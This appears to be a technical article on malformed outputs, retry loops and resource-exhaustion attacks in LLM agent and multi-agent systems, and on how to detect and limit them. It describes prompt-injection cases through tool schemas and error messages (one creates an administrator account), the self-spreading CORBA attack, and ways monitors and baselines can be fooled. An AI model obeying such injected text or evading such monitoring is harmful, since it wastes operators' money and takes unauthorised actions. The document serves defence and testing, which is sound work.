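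However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers tested ten finished skills, unchanged, on three new inputs each, and the skills kept an average of 92 percent of their original amplification. A user who installed one would probably pay extra every time the agent used it.

### Schemas and descriptions that do not match the tool

A supplier can cause real format errors by publishing the wrong schema. If the courier's schema names a field `parcel_id` but its server accepts only `parcel_number`, the model will follow the schema and the server will reject the call. The call does have the wrong format for the server, even though it matches the documentation exactly.

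Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) call this schema inconsistency in *MCP-DPT*, which catalogues 49 attacks on MCP systems. They warn that it can produce malformed calls, bypass validation or trigger hidden functions. They assign the first responsibility for stopping it to the client, the software that connects the agent to the server. They describe the problem but report no experiments and no measurements of retries or cost.

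Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *AgentPerturb*, but they studied accidental errors, not attacks. They altered the information given to agents in 12 ways, three of which affected the published descriptions and schemas of tools. They also measured token use for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Its successful runs used 73 percent more tokens on average across all 12 kinds of change, and they used the most tokens when tool information was incorrect.

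The median cost of a successful run stayed almost the same, and a few runs that resembled loops caused most of the increase. A team that tests a mismatched schema only once or twice could easily miss them.

Xu and colleagues then compared four kinds of edit to the tool information.

| Edit | Tests | Fall in success rate, percentage points | Change in mean tokens per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
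| False description of a tool | 19 | 21.1 | +97,616 |
| Changed list of allowed values | 6 | 16.7 | −2,452 |
| Nonexistent tool added | 23 | 4.3 | −19,691 |
| Real tool removed | 19 | 5.3 | +11,652 |

The groups are small and contain different tasks, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the edit that used the most resources, giving a tool a false description, need not cause any format error. The tool still accepts calls, and the agent gets no signal that it has misunderstood what the tool does.

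Xu and colleagues link the high resource use caused by incorrect tool information to agents repeatedly guessing how to call a tool. In their example, an agent tried different argument formats until one worked at step 6, whereas in the unaltered run it made the same call at step 2. The false information came from notes about an earlier conversation, though, not from the tool's schema. The experiment makes it plausible that a wrong schema causes resource-intensive retries, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

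Contradictory instructions can make every attempt fail. Felendler and colleagues tested this on agents that write a short program to call several tools at once. If the program fails, the agent gives the error to the model, which writes a new program. They built a database server with a description that included an instruction to refresh the session immediately after opening a connection. Refreshing the session invalidated the connection, so all later steps failed. The model followed the same instructions in each new program, so those programs failed too.

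This was also an experiment, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers report that the agent kept rewriting its program without ever running the intended query, but they do not give the number of attempts, the tokens used or the success rate. Their general description of such agents includes a retry limit, so an endless loop suggests that this test had no limit or a very high one. The programs could also be well formed and pass a syntax check, because the fault lay in the order of the calls.

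An agent that trusts a tool's error messages risks unauthorised actions as well as a higher bill. In another test by Felendler and colleagues, a tool's error message contained an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent copied the message into the model's context, and the next program created the account before running the user's query.

### Questions to ask before admitting a tool

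Most useful tools can reject an argument and ask for a correction. A parcel-tracking service, for example, has to reject an impossible parcel number. The team should therefore find out which rules the tool can enforce. Software can check rules in the schema, such as a required field or a number of digits, but a person usually has to check rules that appear only in the description. Warning signs include an argument with no obvious connection to the task and a reply that requests another call without returning any data.

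**Number of calls before a result.** The team can send a valid call to the tool directly, without a model, and follow its instructions until it returns a result. A parcel lookup should take one call. The count should include progress messages as well as rejections, because the *Clawdrain* runs became expensive without extra repairs. It should also include rejections returned as ordinary text, which an agent framework may record as successes. The team should repeat the test, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe servers that work normally until users trust them and then change.

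If the agent forwards a tool's format error to the model, the only check on whether the error is true is the model's own judgement. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found none in which the model suspected that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. A better check is for the agent's code to compare the rejected call with a copy of the schema saved when the team admitted the tool. If the call matches, the tool has either sent a false format error, changed its schema or applied a rule that the schema does not contain. Asking the model to fix its formatting is then unlikely to help, and the agent should report a fault in the tool instead.

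The comparison won't show whether a published rule serves any purpose, so someone still has to ask the courier why it needs a list of 2,000 numbers to find one parcel.

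## Detecting format failures in systems of several agents

When one agent gives up on a malformed output, another may take over the task and fail for the same reason. Each agent stays within its own retry limit, but together they use several times the normal number of model calls on one customer's question. To notice this, a team needs records that link the model calls for each question across agents.

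### What to record for each call

A trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls, errors and token counts in one run. Most agent software already produces the necessary data but scatters it. The retry code holds the attempt number, the provider's response contains the token counts, and the parser's error often goes to a separate log. The team should combine them into one record per attempt, including attempts that the network client resends.

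| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent that made the call, and its model | Lookup agent, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Parent task | An identifier for the customer's question and one for the call that led to this one | Task 71, call 1 |
| Parse result | Accepted, or the layer that rejected the output | Rejected by the validator |
| Error type | A short code with the tool and field | Wrong field, `get_order`, `order_number` |
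| Attempt number | The position among the tries at this step | 2 |
| Tokens | Tokens read, read from the cache, and written | 6,600, 6,000 and 400 |
| Length limit | Whether the output stopped at the cap | No |

A short error code is easier to compare than the full message, which may contain positions or times that change with every attempt. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, reduce every event to a similar signature. For a tool call, it contains the tool's name, the operation and whether the call succeeded, but not the text. For format failures, the signature also needs the error code, since a success flag alone would not distinguish a missing brace from a wrong field.

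Mazhar and colleagues also log which agent the system selects next, what agents read from and write to shared memory, and which earlier outputs each new output depends on. A team can use these records to trace a malformed message from the agent that stored it in memory to the agents that later read it.

### Four signals from the same records

- **Parse-failure rate:** rejected outputs divided by all outputs, with first attempts also counted separately.
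- **Calls per completed step:** all model calls in a task divided by the steps it has finished.
- **Repeated identical errors:** the number of times the same error code appears in one task.
- **Tokens without progress:** the tokens a task has used since its last completed step.

A completed step has to be something the agent's code can check, such as a parcel status for order 48213. The model's own statements should not count, because an agent stuck in a loop could report progress on every call. A tool's progress messages should not count either. In the two OpenClaw runs described earlier that had no extra rejections, only calls per completed step and tokens used without progress would have risen.

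*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) shows why the number of completed steps matters. Each of its 25 agents holds a coded message that only one other agent can decode, and agents can write only to their direct neighbours. The researchers know the shortest route for every message and therefore the minimum number of messages, which is 624 for agents arranged in a chain, or about 25 per agent. The table gives averages over three runs, and the fourth column is total messages divided by the number of successful agents.

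| Model | Total messages | Agents that succeeded | Messages per successful agent | Duplicate messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 601 | 85% | 28 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 553 | 55% | 40 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,248 | 91% | 55 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1,692 | 3% | Over 2,000 | 83% |

Qwen3.8-27B sent the fewest messages in total, but only because nearly half its agents never finished. GLM-5.2 succeeded most often but sent twice the minimum number of messages. Its totals varied widely between runs, and one bad run may account for much of the excess.

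The message format also affected the number of messages sent. When agents wrote free text instead of filling in fixed fields, GLM-5.2's total fell to 573, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 581 to 1,139. A team that changes its message format should therefore measure its normal message count again. One model call can send several messages, so these totals can't be read as numbers of calls.

### A failure that passes between agents

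Suppose the online shop now has a coordinating agent that can pass a question to a lookup agent, a courier agent or a search agent, each with one retry. The coordinator has read a supplier's page that uses `order_number` and repeats that name in its instructions, although the schema requires `order_id`. The table shows the trace for one customer's question, with the same context and message sizes as in the earlier cost example.

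| Call | Agent | Attempt | Result | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | 1 | Accepted | 6,200 |
| 2 | Lookup | 1 | Wrong field | 6,400 |
| 3 | Lookup | 2 | Wrong field | 7,000 |
| 4 | Coordinator | 1 | Accepted | 6,600 |
| 5 | Courier | 1 | Wrong field | 6,400 |
| 6 | Courier | 2 | Wrong field | 7,000 |
| 7 | Coordinator | 1 | Accepted | 7,000 |
| 8 | Search | 1 | Wrong field | 6,400 |
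| 9 | Search | 2 | Wrong field | 7,000 |

The nine calls use 60,000 tokens and complete nothing. A separate counter for each agent shows at most two failures, which a single unlucky step could produce. Grouping the same records by task shows six identical errors in nine calls.

Such handovers are common when something goes wrong. Mazhar and colleagues corrupted the data that agents extracted from files and compared the resulting traces with normal ones. Of the runs whose sequence of events changed, 80.6 percent switched to different agents or tools or reordered the steps.

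The shop's software should create the task identifier when the question arrives and copy it into every later call, retry, sub-task and stored message. A sub-task can have its own identifier if it also keeps the original. The model should not write the identifier, because the model could garble it, or an attacker's text could make the model use a different one. When a message goes to another organisation's agent, the shop's code can store the identifier with the request and attach it to the reply.

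The identifier is also reliable only if the software keeps conversations apart. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults in gateways, the software that routes requests to several model providers. In one, a test gateway kept conversation histories in a shared cache. It preserved context almost perfectly with five simultaneous sessions, but with 100, fragments of other conversations got into the histories and the preservation score fell to about 28 percent. Every request still returned a success code. A malformed output could reach another task in the same way and appear under the wrong identifier.

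An attacker can also spread the damage over thousands of tasks, causing two failures in each. Grouping the records by tool, source document or customer account would help reveal this.

### An alarm for five failures in 20 calls

Suppose 2 percent of the shop's calls normally fail, and an alarm goes off when at least five of 20 calls fail. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures is:

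C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* calls fail. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the sum of the results for zero to four failures.

| Failure rate | Chance of an alarm in one window of 20 calls |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 99.4% |

At the normal failure rate, the alarm goes off by chance in about 4 of every 100,000 windows. At a 50 percent failure rate, it goes off in 99 percent of them. The alarm usually misses a rise to 10 percent, but if failures are independent, that rise increases the average number of attempts only from 1.02 to 1.11, even with unlimited retries.

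The number of false alarms depends on how often the software checks for failures. An agent system that makes 100,000 calls a day fills 5,000 separate windows of 20 calls, which gives one false alarm about every five days. If the software instead checks the latest 20 calls after every new call, it also catches groups of failures that are split across two separate windows, and false alarms occur about once a day. An agent with a normal failure rate of 5 percent would need a higher threshold, since this one would cause about 13 false alarms a day even with separate windows.

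### Why retries break the calculation

Retries are rarely independent, because the cause of the original failure is often still in the context. Suppose four in every 1,000 requests contain something that makes all five permitted attempts fail, while every other request succeeds at once. About 2 percent of calls still fail, as before, but each bad request now produces five failures in a row, which is enough to set off the alarm. If the agent handles one request at a time, 100,000 calls will produce nearly 400 alarms, compared with the earlier estimate of about one, which assumed independent failures.

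Those alarms point to real, persistent failures. But a few awkward customer names could produce the same pattern as an attack, so the figure of 4 in 100,000 does not prove that one occurred.

Counting only first attempts removes the effect of retries. In this example, 0.4 percent of first attempts fail, and the chance of five failures in 20 first attempts is about 1 in 67 million. A separate rule can flag any step that reaches its last permitted attempt.

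A single cause, such as a supplier renaming a field, can still make many first attempts fail together. Suppose the failure rate is 1 percent in 49 of every 50 windows and 51 percent in the other. The average is again 2 percent, but the alarm now goes off in about 2 percent of windows, roughly 500 times as often as calculated.

Pandey and Singh describe such a shared cause in a test with 100 agents. A model provider briefly returned a server error, and all the agents retried after the same fixed delay. Their requests collided at every retry and exceeded the provider's rate limit, so 25 percent failed permanently. None of these failures was a malformed output. An alarm that counted all errors together would have reported a format problem that did not exist, which is one reason to record the error type.

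A team can avoid the independence assumption by running the alarm on several weeks of old records and counting how often it would have gone off. The team should do this separately for each tool and model. The records may include undetected attacks, so someone should check the windows with the most failures before accepting them as normal.

### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

A fixed rule sets a limit in advance, such as three identical errors in one task. In the nine-call trace, this rule would raise an alarm at call 5, when the courier agent repeats the lookup agent's error. Fixed rules work from the first day and are easy to check, but a single limit on the number of calls would suit some tasks badly, since a refund may normally need more calls than a parcel lookup.

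A statistical baseline compares each kind of task with its own history. The alarm for five failures, counted by task, would go off at call 8, but a baseline for calls per question could react sooner if parcel questions normally need only two or three calls. Baselines need enough normal traffic and go out of date when the model or schema changes. If the software updates them automatically, an attacker can raise the failure rate slowly until the higher level looks normal.

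Mazhar and colleagues compare the order of events as well as their number. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one trace into another, then divide by the length of the longer trace. If a run grows from three events to nine while keeping the original three, the difference is 6/9, or 0.67. When they repeated unaltered tasks five times with the models' randomness set to its minimum, the median difference was zero but the mean was still 0.05.

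This comparison needs a normal run of the same task, which is rarely available for real customer questions. A team could instead run a few fixed test questions every night and look for the first event that differs from a normal run.

### Attacks that spread through valid messages

Some attacks on multi-agent systems never produce a malformed output. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a message that makes an agent repeat the message indefinitely and send it to every agent within reach. The wording is harmless, but the system stops doing its work. The researchers compared this message with an injected command to repeat the last action and ask other agents to do the same.

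The experiments covered four models in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and each attack started at a randomly chosen agent. The table shows the average share of agents that stopped doing useful work.

| Agents in the system | CORBA | Repeat command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% |
| 10 | 68% | 47% |

The overall average for CORBA is 78 percent, below the 85 percent that the paper's introduction gives for these frameworks. CORBA's advantage grew with the number of agents because CORBA kept spreading. In another test, where agents could write only to their neighbours, the repeat command reached only the first agent's neighbours, while CORBA spread for about four to eight turns. CORBA blocked 92 to 98 percent of agents when one central agent connected all the others, and 67 to 75 percent when the connections were random.

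The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may be more resistant. The researchers counted blocked agents rather than tokens, so their results give no amplification factor.

Testing each agent alone can miss the danger of connecting them, because an agent can pass on an attack that it resists itself. The CSV agent that Zhang and colleagues built ignored all commands hidden in its data files. But when an attacker controlled it directly and it sent its results to the Gmail agent, the Gmail agent went into a loop in 80 percent of tests and took a wrong action in 75 percent. Between two Gmail agents, the rates were 30 and 50 percent.

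A parse-failure counter could stay at zero throughout a CORBA attack, but duplicate messages and tokens used without progress should rise sharply. Zhou, Li and colleagues suggest resource monitoring as a promising defence.

### Asking a model to find the attack

A language model can read messages or whole traces to look for problems that counters don't measure. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version called self-examination, in which the agent's own model judges an instruction before acting on it. They first asked the model whether the instruction was harmful or broke a policy, then whether it was meant to cause a malfunction. The table shows how often the model flagged the complete request.

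| Attack | Asked about harm | Asked about malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 83.7% | 42.7% |
| Data theft | 100% | 69.3% |
| Repeated action | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong action | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised string | 0% | 30% |
| Similar-looking characters | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% |

Asking about malfunction caught a few of the attacks that waste resources but missed more of the openly harmful ones. The study is from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. These attacks are still difficult to detect because a request to repeat an action can be ordinary, and only its effect on the whole system shows that something is wrong.

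Zhou, Li and colleagues placed a monitoring model inside the multi-agent system. Depending on which model the agents used, its average scores were 0.07 to 0.23 for CORBA, 0.42 to 0.79 for the repeat command and 0.005 for normal messages. The researchers conclude that the monitor has difficulty recognising CORBA. But CORBA's lowest average was 14 times that of normal messages, so a lower threshold might catch more attacks. The averages do not show how much individual scores vary, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would also flag many normal messages.

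They also measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. With Llama 3, CORBA messages scored 1.95 and normal messages 1.93, too close to tell them apart.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) shows that text can also slow monitoring models by making them reason for much longer than usual. A lightweight counter should therefore raise the first alarm, and a model can then help explain the trace.

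### Following a failure back to its source

In the nine-call trace, three agents fail, but the wrong field name comes from the coordinator's instructions. A graph-based monitor records which outputs enter each agent's context, so it can link the three failures to those shared instructions, and the instructions to the supplier's page.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use such a graph to track false claims. Their monitor works on the messages between agents, follows each claim's history and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. The researchers did not test malformed outputs, but their mathematical model is one way to think about how these might spread.

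In that model, an agent with the error passes it along each connection with probability β per round, and an affected agent recovers with probability δ. The layout contributes a number ρ, the spectral radius of the table of connections, which measures how strongly the connections can multiply an error. While few agents have the error, the number affected is multiplied each round by about:

1 − δ + βρ

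The error therefore spreads when βρ is greater than δ. Suppose half of the affected agents recover in each round, so δ is 0.5. For a coordinator that exchanges messages with nine other agents, ρ is 3. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8 and the failures die out. If an attacker raises β to 0.2, the multiplier rises to 1.1 and the failures spread. When ten agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 9, and a β of 0.1 is enough to give a multiplier of 1.4.

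These recovery rates are invented. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with false claims, the best-fitting recovery rates were between 0 and 2.5 percent per round. Agents probably recover from format errors more often, because a parser rejects the output immediately. A team would need to measure both probabilities from its own traces before using the formula.

Automated failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Kostromin and colleagues list MAST, Who&When and AgentTracer as examples of this research. They object that researchers in this area judge a run only by whether its final answer is correct, and so overlook wasteful retries that end in success.

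An error can also appear in a different agent from the one that caused it. Mazhar and colleagues can find the first event that differs from a normal run, but they note that this does not identify the earlier output that caused the difference. In the shop's trace, the first rejected output came from the lookup agent, so a tool that attributed the failure to the first visible error would identify the wrong agent.

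A team can measure an attribution tool's accuracy by planting malformed messages at known points and checking whether the tool finds them. It should score the agent and the call separately, because the odds of guessing each correctly differ. With four agents and nine calls, as in the example, random guessing would name the right agent a quarter of the time and the right call a ninth of the time. The test should include runs that recover from the malformed message, since those also cost money.

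### High cost and wrong answers

A run that uses unusually many tokens has not necessarily failed. Mazhar and colleagues tested this connection with 614 pairs of normal and altered runs on 32 tasks involving files. The alterations included swapped table columns, text-recognition errors and blurred images. The table shows the results of an analysis focused on GPT-5-mini, with token use relative to the normal run.

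| Effect of the altered data | Share of runs | Median token use |
|---|---|---|
| Different sequence, same outcome | 40.3% | 1.5 times normal |
| Same sequence, different outcome | 15.3% | Normal |
| Different sequence and outcome | 39.9% | 0.71 times normal if the run ended early, 2.1 times if it ran longer |
| No change | 4.5% | Not given |

Token use is a good measure of waste but a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Only 16.3 percent of runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens ended with a correct answer. Runs that used less than 1.2 times the normal number did little better, at 23.8 percent.

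Corrupted data may make a task harder and also make the model use more tokens, so the low figure for runs with high token use does not show that retries caused the errors. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the model even with clean files. Most of the alterations changed the content of the data, not the format of the model's output. The alteration perhaps closest to a format fault, an encoding error, had the highest median token use, at 2.4 times normal, and 23.3 percent of the runs with that error reached the same outcome as the normal run.

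### Telling an attack from an accident

Pandey and Singh describe a software fault in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that could be mistaken for an attack on the output format. When a model made several valid tool calls at once, the gateway gave every piece of the reply the same index number. The receiving software then joined the arguments of separate calls into invalid JSON and saved it in the conversation history, even though the gateway reported success.

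The parsing error appeared only on the next turn, so developers suspected the network. LiteLLM's maintainers have since fixed the fault. Developers would have found it much sooner by comparing the provider's raw output with the text that reached the parser, so the team should keep both for rejected outputs, or at least a fingerprint of each.

The most expensive published case also began with an accident. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the report. A financial company was using an agent to correct irregularities in its accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a damaged empty entry), and the tool it used to format the record failed.

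The agent kept trying to correct the record. In less than an hour, it made over 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill stresses that no attacker was involved.

The average cost was about $3.30 per call. At the GPT-6.2 Sol prices used earlier, that would pay for 330,000 output tokens, so the bill probably included paid services other than a language model. The agent made more than four calls a second, enough to fill a 20-call window in five seconds. If the software had recorded the formatting failures, the alarm for five failures could have gone off before the agent spent $100.

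Several checks can help separate the two explanations:

- **When the failures began.** A sudden rise across all customers just after a software update suggests a fault. Failures that follow one account, document or supplier make an attack more likely, though a single damaged file can do the same.
- **Whether removing the suspect input stops them.** The team can replay the task in a test environment without the document or tool. This identifies the trigger but not the motive of whoever supplied it.
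- **Whether the input changes after a fix.** A damaged record stays the same, whereas an attacker may try new wording or a new account.

In the accounting case, someone with permission to edit the ledger could have entered the same damaged value on purpose and produced an identical trace. The ledger's change history, which shows who or what last wrote to that entry, would be better evidence of intent than the trace.

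## Limiting retries without stopping useful work

A damaged record and a hostile supplier can produce the same trace, so an agent's limits have to work before anyone knows the cause. The earliest chance to save money is during generation, because valid output needs no format retry.

### Blocking malformed tokens as the model writes

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software uses the scores to pick the next token. Constrained decoding adds a check before the pick. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes this check as a mask that marks each token 1 if it can still lead to a valid output and 0 if it cannot. The software discards every token marked 0 and picks from the rest.

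The table follows the online shop's call for order 48213, assuming the decoder also enforces the five-digit rule.

| End of the text so far | Tokens the mask allows | Tokens it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "` | Beginnings of `get_order` | Any other tool name |
| `{"order_` | `id` | `number` |
| `"4821` | Tokens that start with exactly one digit | Letters, two digits, a closing quotation mark |
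| `"48213"}` | A closing brace or whitespace | A comma, the end of the output |
| `"48213"}}` | The end of the output or whitespace | Everything else |

The fourth row prevents the missing brace, because the model cannot stop until it has closed the outer object.

Computing the mask is difficult because tokens do not match the units of the grammar. One token may contain `"}}`, which ends a string and two objects at once. Park and colleagues prepare a table in advance that links each token to the pieces of grammar it could complete. Their tool then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token, whereas some earlier methods took over a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. They also found that some existing software blocked valid tokens or never finished preparing a simple grammar. Many tool schemas come from outside suppliers, so a team that hosts its own model should put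 a time limit on grammar preparation.

*Structured Outputs* describes OpenAI's version, which is available from GPT-4o onwards. Older models may have only JSON mode, which is designed to produce valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI promises valid JSON only if the model does not refuse the request and the reply does not stop early, so the agent should check for refusals and incomplete replies before parsing.

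A reply can run to the token limit without breaking the grammar. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, so the mask may keep permitting spaces and line breaks. In the forum post *OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace*, a developer describes replies that began with a valid field and continued with tens of thousands of whitespace characters. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* lists repeated line breaks as a symptom of failed output. Neither source reports how often this happens. A cap on output length limits the damage, and a team that controls the grammar can forbid optional whitespace.

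The agent still needs its own validator, because the provider's software can fail. According to OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024), some customers received invalid output over nearly 50 hours that December.

Constrained decoding can also hide an error that would otherwise be visible. If a customer types the letter O as the last digit of an order number, the mask forces the model to write a digit instead, and the agent may look up the wrong parcel. The schema should therefore give the model another valid choice, such as a tool that asks the customer to check the number. Constrained decoding also can't stop a hostile tool from rejecting valid calls.

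### Repairing an output without calling the model

When a finished output fails to parse, the agent's code can sometimes fix it without using any tokens. For the call with one missing brace, the code adds the brace, parses the result and validates it against the schema. It can also remove the formatting marks that models sometimes put around JSON.

Repair is safe only if the text has one plausible meaning. Suppose a refund call reaches the length cap just after `"amount": 12`. The model may have been about to write 120, but adding the closing braces would produce a valid refund of 12. The code should check why the model stopped before trying a repair. Changing `order_number` to `order_id` is reasonable for a lookup, but guessing at fields is much riskier when the tool moves money.

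*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that parsers that read the same text differently create a security risk, so every component should use the same parsed and validated data. The repair code should also limit input length, because parser vulnerabilities can stall a server. It should record each repair as a format failure, or an attack could go unnoticed until it produced something the code could not fix.

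### Deciding whether another attempt can help

Mittal (2026), in *ChromaFlow*, argues that retries help with temporary failures but do harm when the cause is fixed, such as a missing file or a command that always fails. He recommends a limit for each task and tool. For the shop, the distinction leads to these rules:

| What the agent's code finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A finished output with one obvious repair | Repair it locally |
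| Any other syntax or schema error | Retry once with the validator's error, and stop if the same error code returns |
| An output cut off at the length cap | Retry once with a higher cap or a request for a shorter output |
| A refusal | Stop and tell the customer |
| A tool's format error about a call that matches the saved schema | Report a tool fault without asking the model for a correction |
| A timeout during a lookup | Wait for a randomised time and retry |
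| A timeout during an action that changes something | Follow the rules for repeated actions below |

ChromaFlow's results are weak evidence for the retry advice in particular. Mittal tested his agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The original version answered 29 correctly, and a version with more planning and recovery answered 27. Recorded tool failures rose from 170 to 282, and the estimated cost from $197 to $232. But the new version changed many things at once, and total attempts rose only from 57 to 58. Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be chance.

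Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed scheme in *SHIELDA*. They reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of error, including malformed output. Their software matches each type to an immediate action, a decision about whether the task continues, and a repair of the agent's state. For a failed tool call, the immediate action is to wait and retry, then escalate to a person or another program if the retry fails.

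Their one case study shows the risk of choosing a response by type alone. A coding agent tried to change a protected file, and GitHub rejected the change for lack of permission. The scheme called for retries first, although every retry would have failed the same way. It then traced the error to the agent's plan and added a rule against editing such files, after which the agent succeeded. Mittal's distinction would have ruled out the retries, since the error message showed that the agent lacked permission. The researchers simulated the monitoring by reading logs themselves and did not measure any savings.

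Leaving a failed attempt in the context when retrying uses tokens and may encourage the same error, but some models in Gumaan's and Woo's experiments did worse when all trace of the failure was removed. A sensible compromise is to replace the failed output with one short line, written by the agent's own code, that names the correct field. The retry should also use some randomness.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar compromise on tool results. They compared keeping all earlier results, deleting them, and replacing them with short factual summaries written by code. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than the alternatives on one set of tasks. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents whose earlier results were deleted completed 2 of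 12 with either. Failed outputs contain less that an agent needs later, so deleting them is probably less harmful.

### One retry budget for the whole task

Separate retry limits multiply when layers are nested, and they reset whenever a new agent takes over. The shop's software avoids both problems by keeping one shared retry budget for each customer's question, outside the agents' control. Every layer must deduct from this budget before any call that follows a failure, including a handover to another agent. A restart or a new tool name does not refill the budget. If a library cannot check the budget, the team should turn off that library's retries.

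In the earlier nine-call trace, three agents used the same wrong field name. With a shared budget of three recovery calls, the system would have stopped after call 5, having used 32,600 tokens instead of 60,000. If the rule against repeating an error also applied to the whole task, the system would have stopped after call 3, at 19,600 tokens.

A circuit breaker applies the same idea across tasks. When failures involving one tool pass a set level, such as the alarm threshold of five in 20 calls, the software stops calling that tool. After a pause, it allows a single test call and resumes normal service if that succeeds. The breaker should block as little as possible. If one customer's messages cause all the failures, blocking the tool for that customer is enough.

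### Actions that may already have happened

Repeating a parcel lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice. If the shop's own parser rejected the call, the refund never ran and a retry is safe. A timeout or format error from the payment tool doesn't prove that the refund didn't run. A faulty or hostile tool could issue the refund and then report that the call was malformed.

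Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, accept two justifications for repeating an action. The first is proof that the earlier attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. The second is that the tool accepts an idempotency key, which is a label for one intended action. A tool that supports these keys will not carry out the same action twice under the same key. If an agent looks up a refund it requested and finds nothing, that is not sufficient proof, because the first attempt may still be running or its result may not be visible yet. In either case, a second request without the key would create a duplicate.

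In the simulated services of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), some actions that appear to have timed out take effect between 40 seconds and two hours later. Liu, Liu and Lu report no duplicates in 432 such cases where the agent resent the request with its original key.

The agent's code should create and attach the key, because a model can choose the wrong one. Liu, Liu and Lu showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key together with an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. An attacker who can add text to the context could presumably exploit Luna's mistake.

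Checking before a retry still helps if the tool does not accept keys. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, using simulated tools and a small Gemini model. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the agent repeated an action in 72 percent of runs when it retried without checking, and in 20 percent when software checked the result first and attached a key. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking.

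In a separate test at a medium fault level, agents that checked without retrying produced duplicates in 20 percent of runs and completed 80 percent of tasks, compared with 28 and 72 percent for agents that checked and then retried. The differences are small, but there is no sign that retrying helped once the agent had checked.

### Token budgets in *Bounded Autonomy*

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a full system around a budget that retries cannot renew. Trusted software divides each task into steps and gives each step one token allowance, based on normal runs. Before every model call, a gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use, and it returns the unused ones afterwards. A step counts as complete only when the software has confirmed the result in the business's own records.

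If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent can continue only by drawing on a shared recovery pool. The pool holds 10 percent of the task's total budget and allows three recovery attempts for the whole task. The software restarts the step with a context that contains only confirmed facts.

The researchers used 127 customer-service and similar tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack. The comparison agent had the same steps but no token budgets.

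| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Saving | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | 76% | 76% |
| Padding that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Not given | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

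None of the attacks used format errors. The false timeouts are the closest, since each came with an instruction to retry. The defence saved the least against them because four timeouts had increased token use by only 22 percent. The budget could save more against a tool that kept returning errors, but the researchers did not test one.

The recovery pool raised the defended agent's task completion under false timeouts from 31 to 55 percent, averaged over all attack strengths. For the other two attacks, it raised completion from 21 to 58 percent and from 23 to 64 percent. A team that copied the budgets but left out recovery would probably lose many legitimate tasks. The full design takes considerable work, because someone has to define the steps of each task and a reliable way to confirm each one.

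### Four limits in *Persistent Billable State*

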